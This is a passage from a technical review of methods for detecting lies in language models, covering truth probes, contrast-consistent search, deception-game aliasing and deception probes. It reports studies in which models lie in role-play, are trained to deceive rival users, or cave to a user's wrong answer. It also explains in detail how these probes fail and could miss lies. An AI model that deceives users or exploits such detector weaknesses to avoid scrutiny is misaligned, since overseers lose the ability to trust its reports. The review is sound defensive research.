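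These results suggest that a model prompted to play Darwin still represents the aether as a falsehood, so its statement is a lie in the broad sense, or fiction. After character training the statement is closer to an honest mistake, since the model usually defends the claim and reasons from it. But the researchers kept the persona prompt in place during these tests, so they didn't show that the belief persists when the model is out of character. The probe scores have a limitation as well, which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out: the claims appeared in the user's message, so the model might not have made them itself. (Scoring them as the model's own words gave much the same result.)

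Even prompting had some effect inside the model. For all 15 personas, the probes scored claims the persona would have accepted higher, relative to similar falsehoods it would have rejected. The probes therefore distinguish what the persona would believe, even where they provide little evidence that the model has come to believe it.

### An answer that changes during a conversation

A model may also change its answer because of something the user says. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what the user does in a follow-up message, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer the user supplies. Asking again or agreeing almost never corrected an error. Supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors, and supplying a plausible wrong answer often changed a right answer to a wrong one.

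Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Canberra, the user insists that it is Sydney, and the model gives in. The new answer is an honest mistake if the user has persuaded the model, and a lie if the model is only being agreeable. The model may also be copying the user's word without any view on whether it is right. Tran measured the probability that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned to its own answer being true. When a user had talked the model out of a right answer, that probability fell by 0.85 on average. This suggests that the model often didn't believe its new answer, which would make that answer a lie in the broad sense. But the low probability might also be a reaction to the contradiction in the conversation.

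Other measures of confidence gave different results on the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy held steady or rose. The probability it assigned to the wording of its answers often rose over the same turns. The score from a correctness probe, which Tran trained on the first answers and then left unchanged, rose both when the model stuck to a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. On four of the other five models, the probe result did not hold up on new questions. A researcher who treated one of these measures as the model's belief could therefore label the same answer a lie or an honest mistake, depending on which measure they chose.

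Tran also followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again. Repeating the question further corrected two of them, and asking it in a fresh conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Errors this persistent may be false beliefs, and therefore honest mistakes, but the model may also have been repeating its best guess each time without believing it. When it could decline to answer, it did so on 94% of these questions, which suggests it was guessing. This is a weak test of belief, though, because the model also declined to answer 62% of the questions it had been getting right.

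## Truth probes and what their labels teach them

Asking a model the same question again shows how firmly it sticks to an answer, but not whether it believes the answer. Researchers therefore build truth probes to detect from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes how such probes serve as lie detectors. If the probe classifies the model's own output as false, that counts as a sign of lying.

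When model B says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that tracks the model's beliefs scores the answer as true and raises no alarm. If the probe tracks truth instead, it scores the answer as false, and the user wrongly concludes that model B lied. Researchers can't tell from the usual training examples which kind of probe they have built.

### How researchers build a truth probe

The procedure has three steps:

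1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Feed the statements to the model one at a time and record an activation for each, usually at one layer and at the end of the statement.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activation, then test it on statements it has not seen.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect truth probes to work. Writers who state that the sun orbits the Earth are likely to go on to call this an old misconception, whereas writers who get the facts right are more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts text well therefore needs some internal record of whether the last statement was true.

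They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science. For most topics they took a fact from a table, such as hydrogen having the atomic number 1, and made a false statement by swapping in the value from another row. They required the statements to rest on information in the model's training data. They trained a classifier, a small neural network with an output between 0 and 1, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

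The probes averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b, two small Meta models, at the best layer of each. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples, gave only 54%. On LLaMA2-7b the probe reached 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the models had been trained on less text about the elements. They also found that the OPT probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a score of only 0.05, although the statement is true. The word "basketeer" is rare and was probably unfamiliar to the model. Both observations suggest that the probe depends on what the model has learned, although neither is a controlled test.

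In another test, Azaria and Mitchell came closer to studying sincere false statements. They had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, without any instruction to lie, and three people checked them. About half were true, but the probe classified some 70% as true, and its accuracy was at best 64%. The researchers thought it might be classifying anything plausible as true. Raising the threshold for classifying a sentence as true to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

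The probe still tended to rank the true sentences above the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. This does not show that the probe could detect honest mistakes, because the researchers had no evidence that the model believed its false sentences. The model may have been guessing. Some of the labels were also debatable. For example, the claim that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day was labeled "false", but it is true in winter.

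### The difference in means

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simpler probe and simpler statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They chose statements their models were very likely to understand, because they wanted to study how a model represents truth, not how much it knows.

To decide where to read the activations, they gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to label the statement. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto, which is true. If a replacement pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE", that activation affected its judgement. One such place was the end of the statement, including the full stop, and they took their readings there.

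Their probe works like the difference-in-means lie probe described earlier, but compares true statements with false ones:

direction = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation on true statements and μ⁻ is the mean activation on false ones. The score is again the dot product of this direction with a new statement's activation. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the overall mean from every activation, so a score above zero means "true" and one below zero means "false".

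Probes of this kind transferred well between subjects on the larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights. For example, probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used the probe's direction. They added it to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as real truths. On the 13-billion-weight model, a difference-in-means probe trained on statements about the locations of cities, with and without "not", scored 0.85. In the reverse test, which subtracted the direction from true statements, it scored 0.97. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, scored only 0.33 and 0.52 on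 the same tests, although both kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it bears on the standard of use. However, a direction that separates likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. It was found without truth labels and classified truth poorly, so changing the model's answers is not enough to show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't use their simple statements to distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

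### Why the labels cannot separate truth from belief

Both studies reasonably chose statements the model should know, so the model believes nearly every statement labelled true and disbelieves nearly every statement labelled false. Labels based on the facts would therefore be almost the same as labels based on the model's beliefs. The filters in lie-detection tests, including the one in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), have the same effect.

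Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the model believes the statement and −1 if it disbelieves it. The second is 1 if the model carries some further sign that the statement is true, and −1 if it carries a sign that the statement is false. For simplicity, suppose the second number is always right.

The training set contains known truths, at (1, 1), and known falsehoods, at (−1, −1). The difference in means is:

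(1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2)

An honest mistake has the activation (1, −1), so its score is:

(2 × 1) + (2 × −1) = 0

The mistake's score is exactly on the boundary between "true" and "false", so the probe doesn't classify it as either, even though it separates the training examples perfectly, with scores of 4 and −4.

Other directions fit the training examples just as well. The direction (1, 0) depends only on belief and scores the mistake 1, or "true", while (0, 1) depends only on truth and scores it −1, or "false". Adding more examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would never help to choose between them.

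The score of zero also depends on the two numbers having the same scale. If the model recorded belief three times as strongly, the training points would be (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the difference in means would be (6, 2). The mistake, now at (3, −1), would score 18 − 2 = 16, which the probe would read as "true". The labels are the same in both cases, so the change in score comes entirely from how the model encodes the two properties.

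Now suppose the model encodes only belief. The training activations are 1 and −1, and their difference is 2. An honest mistake has an activation of 1, the same as a known truth, so both score 2. The probe learned from truth labels, but it detects belief because the activations encode only belief.

Adding the model's errors to the training set would remove the ambiguity. Suppose the set contains equal numbers of known truths at (1, 1), known falsehoods at (−1, −1), honest mistakes at (1, −1) and truths the model rejects at (−1, 1). The result then depends on which labels the researchers use:

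| Labels | Mean of positives | Mean of negatives | Direction | Score of an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Does the model believe it? | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

If the model encoded only belief, truth labels on this set would give a difference of zero, and no classifier could do better than guessing. That result would show that the activations contained nothing about truth beyond the model's belief.

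Researchers must know which false statements the model believes, but an answer key shows only which statements are false. Real activations also contain thousands of numbers, with nothing to identify what each one represents. Lu's pairs of right answers the model rejected and wrong answers it endorsed are an example of the cases needed, and the probes' outputs on them usually matched the model's own judgement.

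### Negated statements and the case against truth probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised the identification problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a year before they proposed their four standards for belief. They also showed that early truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", a much simpler case than an honest mistake.

They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for three layers of LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. They trained it on statements without negation, then tested it on a new topic and on negated statements from that topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on a wider set, which included the original statements from the test topic and negated statements from another topic. The ranges below cover the three layers.

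| Topic | Accuracy on original statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Accuracy on negated statements after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Most of the original probes did worse on negated statements than guessing, which would give about 50%. Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature that could produce this pattern, which they call "close association". "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, which is a fair sign of truth in a sentence without "not" but usually a sign of falsehood in a negated one. They found a similar reversal in the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about Spanish vocabulary. That probability had a correlation with truth of 0.95 for the original statements and −0.89 for the negated ones.

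Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, which trains a probe to give opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible under their method. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation. At the model's last layer, it gave statements without "not" an average score of 0.968 and negated statements 0.035.

These failures concern particular probes, and better training data might fix them. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument is harder to answer. A supervised probe learns to predict a label, so its training set needs statements that people can label with confidence and that the model is in a position to know. This rules out claims such as "France is hexagonal". Among the statements that remain, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by the scientific community. Researchers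 can remove some of these coincidences, but removing all of them would require including statements they can't label reliably.

Errors in the labels make this worse. Azaria and Mitchell's statements include the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann say is not clearly true. If enough labels follow popular opinion instead of the facts, a probe that detects popular opinion will get a higher score than one that detects truth.

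They also explain why a probe can be accurate without revealing what a model believes. Suppose a man forecasts share prices using advice from his uncle, who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the nephew predicts a fall. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they don't express his uncle's views. Similarly, if a model were reliably wrong about a topic in the probe's training set, the probe could learn to reverse the model's beliefs on that topic. It would catch those mistakes, but it would be a bad lie detector because it would flag sincere statements.

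For this reason, Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The first two resemble their own later standards of accuracy and use. The third, that a representation can be wrong, matters most for honest mistakes. If a probe gave the correct answer even where the model was consistently mistaken, it would be detecting something other than the model's belief.

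One of their proposals is to train probes on probabilities instead of plain facts. The researchers would tell the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then label "The ball drawn is purple" with 0.4. This would show how a probe behaves when the model is uncertain, but it would not separate belief from truth, because a model that accepts the description has the correct degree of belief.

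Accuracy on known facts can't establish that truth probes read belief, though they may do so. Marks and Tegmark's interventions partly answer this objection by providing evidence that the model uses the direction. But they used the same kind of simple statement, so they don't show what the direction represents when the model's belief is false.

### A direction that survives negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated statements and largely fixed them. They found that two directions account for most of the difference between true and false statements. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones. They model an activation as:

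activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives:

- for ordinary statements: 2(t_G + t_P)
- for negated statements: 2(t_G − t_P)
- for an equal mixture of both: 2t_G

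A probe trained only on ordinary statements therefore learns the mixed direction t_G + t_P. Its ability to separate negated statements depends on the dot product of that direction with t_G − t_P:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally long, the result is zero and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the result is negative and the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes often did. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P.

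On LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on ordinary and negated statements combined. The method Bürger and colleagues built on it averaged 94% accuracy on topics left out of training. Logistic regression did about as well when its training data included negated statements. Their method also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations.

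They then tried it on lies the model told in role-play. In one of 26 scenarios, an estate agent needed to sell a house, and a buyer asked about insects. The house had hidden termites in one version of the prompt and no infestation in the other. A probe trained only on simple factual statements correctly classified 94% of the clear lies and clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

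This answers the objection about negation, but not the one about belief. The prompt told the model whether the house had termites, so a false reply contradicted something the model had just read. The researchers also left out replies whose truth was ambiguous, including some with invented details. There were only 104 clear replies, and the first author sorted them by hand. On these replies, a probe that reads truth and a probe that reads belief would give much the same results.

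Bürger later co-wrote *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the study in which many probes failed on models playing characters with false beliefs. It recommends training data in which truth doesn't correlate with other concepts a probe might detect instead. Adding negated statements separated truth from polarity. To catch honest mistakes, the data would need to separate truth from the model's own belief.

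### A game in which two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a related confusion under controlled conditions. It calls it "perfect aliasing" when two possible labels agree on every training example.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt tells the model whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. It replies with a single letter, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter.

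When the user is an ally, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same. If researchers train a truth probe only on these honest trials, they get exactly the probe they would have got by training it to detect the prescribed answer. When the user is a rival, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. On rival trials, therefore:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

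According to the equation, a truth probe can score far below 0.5 on a deceptive model because the probe has been following the prescribed answer all along. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

Jayabahu rewarded Google's Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it deceived the rival on every trial tested. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the true value. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

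Aliasing does not determine which label a probe will follow. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, and probes trained only on these models' ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. When labels are aliased in the training data, researchers can find out what a probe has learned only by testing it where the labels disagree.

### Keeping one probe fixed

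Training a new probe for every condition also makes it unclear whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the new probe. Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and gave it 15 differently worded sets of instructions to deceive rivals, in a version of the game without the letter code. One set of instructions provided a reference probe, and the other 14 provided the tests.

New probes trained separately for each wording had truth AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. The fixed reference probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so the new probes' low scores do not by themselves show that certain instructions reversed the model's representation of the truth. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Their accuracy on honest examples therefore did not indicate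 that their results would differ on deceptive ones.

A fixed probe can also mislead. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the flag by comparing the lengths of two queues. A fixed probe from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on Gemma-2-9B, while new probes reached 1.000 at deeper layers. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of probe before concluding that a representation has changed, along with some other precautions:

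- Train truth probes on honest and deceptive examples together, where labelled examples of deception exist.
- Vary the output symbols independently of the answers they stand for.
- Report how often the model deceives separately for each true answer, and compare ways of inducing deception only between models that behave alike.
- Read activations at equivalent positions in different models' chat formats, and report the uncertainty of every result.

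Including deceptive examples is the most useful advice and the hardest to follow, because developers may have no labelled lies from a model if nobody has yet caught it lying.

Even this remedy does not separate truth from belief. The system prompt always gives the flag's real value, so a model that accepts the prompt has a true belief whether it is talking to an ally or a rival. Jayabahu says the probe may just be reading a retained copy of the prompt, and claims only that the true value is recoverable, not that the model believes it. There is also little evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of the fully deceptive Gemma model made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful.

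If the prompt stated that the flag was 1 when it was really 0, the model could sincerely tell an ally "1", and its activations would contain no information about the real value. A probe trained on the original game would presumably score the answer as true. To distinguish a belief probe from a truth probe, researchers need false beliefs they know about in advance, on subjects where the model could also have some trace of the right answer.

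## Contrast-consistent search and the limits of consistency

Truth probes learn from statements labeled true or false, so nobody can be sure whether they detect truth or the model's belief. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without these labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. They worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters would give false answers the raters couldn't spot.

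Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on a property of truth that researchers can check without knowing the facts. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so if "Cats are mammals" is true, "Cats are not mammals" is false. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that follows this pattern. But a false belief also follows it, as long as the model rejects the belief's negation.

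### How CCS trains a probe

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", and answer each one both ways. Call the text that ends in "Yes" x⁺ and the text that ends in "No" x⁻.
2. Feed both texts to the model and record an activation for each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation, μ⁺, from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation, μ⁻, from every "No" activation. Otherwise, the probe could succeed just by detecting the last word.
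4. Train a linear probe on the results. A function called a sigmoid turns its output into a score p(x) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving everything a score of 0.5, so the confidence term penalises any pair in which neither score is close to zero. To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and a result above 0.5 means "Yes".

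*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers still have to build datasets with clear positive and negative cases. They also have to decide which end of the scale means "true", because the two terms don't determine this. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also sketched a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and". *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, or false output that a model presents as fact, still includes CCS and uses labels to choose the reading.

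Choosing the version of a probe that better matches the answer key can go wrong when a model makes many honest mistakes. Suppose a probe reads a model's beliefs perfectly, and the model is right about only 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The probe matches the answer key 40% of the time, and the reversed probe matches it 60% of the time. If researchers choose the more accurate version, they get a probe that marks all the model's beliefs as false, including the 40 correct ones. On easier questions, where the model is mostly right, they would choose the correct version, and the probe would mark the model's mistakes as true.

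### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering questions about a passage. The models, which included RoBERTa, GPT-J and T5, are small and old by today's standards. The averages leave out one of the six, T0, because its developers had trained it on most of the same datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
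|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, after correcting its bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

This result was surprising because CCS used no labels in training. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for asking the model and applying the bias correction.

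In the test closest to lie detection, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to try to make the model give more wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations kept information that the answers had lost. But a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on UnifiedQA, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate the errors. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were lying, and recommended that others do so.

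The answer key is also the wrong standard for judging whether CCS detects beliefs, because even a perfect belief detector would be marked wrong whenever the model believed something false. CCS was 82.1% accurate, so it disagreed with the key on about 18% of questions. On some of these the probe may have misidentified the model's belief, and on others it may have correctly identified a false one.

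### The loss for an honest mistake

Model B believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that follows this belief might give "Sydney is the capital" a score of 0.98 and its negation 0.02. The consistency term is (0.98 − 0.98)² = 0 and the confidence term is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the total loss is 0.0004. A probe that followed the truth would reverse the two scores and have the same loss.

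| What the probe does | Score for "Sydney is the capital" | Score for its negation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows model B's belief | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Follows the truth | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| Is undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.882 |

The objective therefore favours a firm and coherent opinion, whether or not it is true. The loss does not determine whether training produces a probe that tracks belief, as a lie detector should, or one that tracks the truth and makes model B look like a liar.

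### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the objective

Truth and belief are not the only possibilities. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a study from Google, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions fits the CCS objective perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it does not. The feature could be anything, such as whether the question has more than ten words. Now define a probe by:

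p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Both terms of the loss are zero:

consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h(q). This gives "Yes" for every long question and "No" for every short one, and no probe can have a lower loss. For a set of 20 questions, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, ways to assign the answers, and each has a probe with the lowest possible loss.

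A second theorem covers probes with intermediate scores. Choose any set of answers you like. Wherever an existing probe gives a different answer, replace both of its scores with 1 minus the score. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 both before and after. The original confidence term does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it checks only for scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a flaw and use a symmetrical version:

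confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

With this version, the term is 0.01 both times, so the new probe has the same loss as the old one and gives whatever answers you chose.

These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. In practice, the result depends on what is easy to find in the activations, which has to be tested by experiment.

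### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues planted other features in the prompts and checked whether CCS found those instead. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and two versions of T5. They trained each CCS probe from 50 random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

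In one experiment, the model read film reviews and the probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive. The researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, all three methods became no better than guessing at judging the reviews, with 50% accuracy. PCA and k-means had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and so had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A CCS probe can do this with a low loss by scoring "positive" high with one word and "negative" high with the other, as in the first theorem. A probe that detected only the word would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get equal scores.

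In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said that she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes mostly learned Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, showing a clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one used earlier in the prompt, without representing anyone's opinion.

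That explanation fits their third experiment less well, because the prompt never gave Alice's view on the text in question. It described her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying that a text is about a company, and included examples of her doing so. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate, as did the probes on instruction-tuned T5.

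The prompts were artificial, so these experiments don't show how often CCS goes wrong in ordinary use. But real users also state opinions. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a CCS probe has learned to follow the user's opinion. The probe will miss the lie if the model has learned that the capital is Canberra but agrees with the user anyway, and it will flag an honest correction as a lie.

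### Why the most prominent feature tends to win

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help to explain these results. They trained CCS on nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, using 30 random starting points for each. Average accuracy was 99% or more on simple statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations. It was 87% on film reviews, but only 59% on a dataset about causes and effects called COPA, and 54% on one about whether one sentence follows from another. (These figures come from activations at the answer word.)

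They then removed each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS had worked well. With the confidence term alone, accuracy was between 81% and 100%. With the consistency term alone, it was between 60% and 70%. Ruling out the trivial solution of scoring everything 0.5 helped the consistency term little, and accuracy was then between 58% and 77%. Consistency, the property that was supposed to identify truth, therefore contributed less to accuracy than confidence did. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. This fits the earlier finding by Farquhar and colleagues that CCS and PCA give similar answers more often than their accuracies would predict.

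COPA contains an example that nobody planted. One item gives the sentence "A man cut in front of me in the long line" and asks whether "I confronted him" or "I smiled at him" is the more likely result. The options differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility. Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the strongest activations along the most consistent direction, which seemed to track pleasantness. The next most consistent direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, so the model probably did represent which answer was right, but less prominently.

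They found the second direction with their own method, which ranks all the directions by consistency. It adds the two activations in each pair and looks for directions along which these sums vary much less than the activations themselves. When a feature takes opposite values in the two texts, its contributions cancel. If several directions score well, the dataset probably doesn't isolate a single feature. Schouten and Bloem suggest that CCS may have failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests for a similar reason, because it was learning a feature other than truth.

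CCS also does poorly in other recent comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-wrote, introduced a newer method that also works without human labels. The new method was 77% accurate at checking answers to maths problems, compared with 67% for CCS, and 68% accurate at judging which responses were helpful, compared with 53%. These comparisons favour CCS, because they use its best results across all layers and both readings of the scale. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which includes CCS among its baselines, reports that unsupervised features had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 on common misconceptions.

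These comparisons all use answer keys, so they show that CCS is a weak way to get right answers, but not how well it detects beliefs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes what CCS extracts as "latent factual beliefs". That describes the aim better than "truth" does, but the experiments with Alice show that the beliefs may not be the model's own.

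### Choosing from a short list of candidates

A good reply to the theorems is that they cover every possible way of answering the questions, while a model's activations encode only some of these and a linear probe can detect even fewer. Farquhar and colleagues credit Burns with suggesting that only a few features will resemble knowledge, so researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Three well-chosen yes-or-no tests would be enough to pick it out from eight candidates.

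One such test is to remove Alice from the prompt, which should make a feature that tracks her opinion disappear. Another is to ask a question that no person can answer. A feature that tracks popular opinion should then be close to 0.5, while a feature that tracks the model's own belief could still be close to 0 or 1. Schouten and Bloem's ranking is a practical way to start the list, although they used COPA's labels to recognise the second direction as the one they wanted.

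Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of features that are consistent under negation would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and all of these opinions can be consistent under negation. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not count such features in a model. The length of the list matters for catching lies because a lie detector has to distinguish the model's own belief from the beliefs of others that it represents.

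A short list would not solve the problem of honest mistakes. Suppose the list for model B contains its own belief, popular opinion and, if the activations encode it, the truth. If the researchers correctly identify the probe for the model's belief, that probe gives "Sydney is the capital" a score of 0.98, and the detector doesn't flag the mistake. Looking for confident answers on hard questions doesn't help either, because a model can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one. The researchers would need questions that the model gets wrong, along with the right answers, to pick out the truth, but CCS was meant to work without an answer key.

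Stricter consistency checks would catch some mistakes. CCS checks each statement only against its negation, but researchers could also compare the model's answers to related questions. If model B believed that the national parliament sits in Canberra and that every national parliament sits in the capital, those beliefs would contradict its belief that Sydney is the capital. The contradiction would show that at least one of the three beliefs was false, but not which one. If model B instead believed that the parliament sits in Sydney, the three beliefs would be consistent and the check would miss the mistake.

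## Deception probes and detectors that question the model

CCS and truth probes look for a property of statements, whereas deception probes learn from examples of lying and honest behaviour. Other detectors question the model after a suspicious answer, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. All of them should separate model C, which lies about Australia's capital, from model A, which is honest and right. Sincerely wrong models like B rarely appear in the training examples or the tests.

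### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, built a deception probe that many later studies have tested. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it under the name "Apollo probe" and describe the method as follows:

1. Take factual sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and cut off the last five words of each.
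2. Put each shortened sentence after a system prompt that tells the model either to be honest or to deceive.
3. Record the activations at the end of the shortened sentence, at one layer, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
4. To score a new reply, average the classifier's output over the whole reply, leaving out any written reasoning.

The labels record which instruction the model was following, not whether the sentence is true. This avoids the main weakness of truth probes, whose labels come from an answer key. Model B isn't trying to deceive anyone, so its answer should resemble the honest examples and get a low score. Model C should get a high score if the model's internal activity is much the same whether or not it was told to lie.

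That proviso is needed because a probe that detected only the instruction to deceive would also separate the training examples perfectly. Such a probe would fail to flag model C if C lied without being instructed to. The persona tests described earlier suggest this kind of failure, since a probe trained on such instructions did worse than guessing when both answers followed the same prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by following the published code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The method gives each reply one average score, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the pieces of text from all the replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of the pieces exceed.

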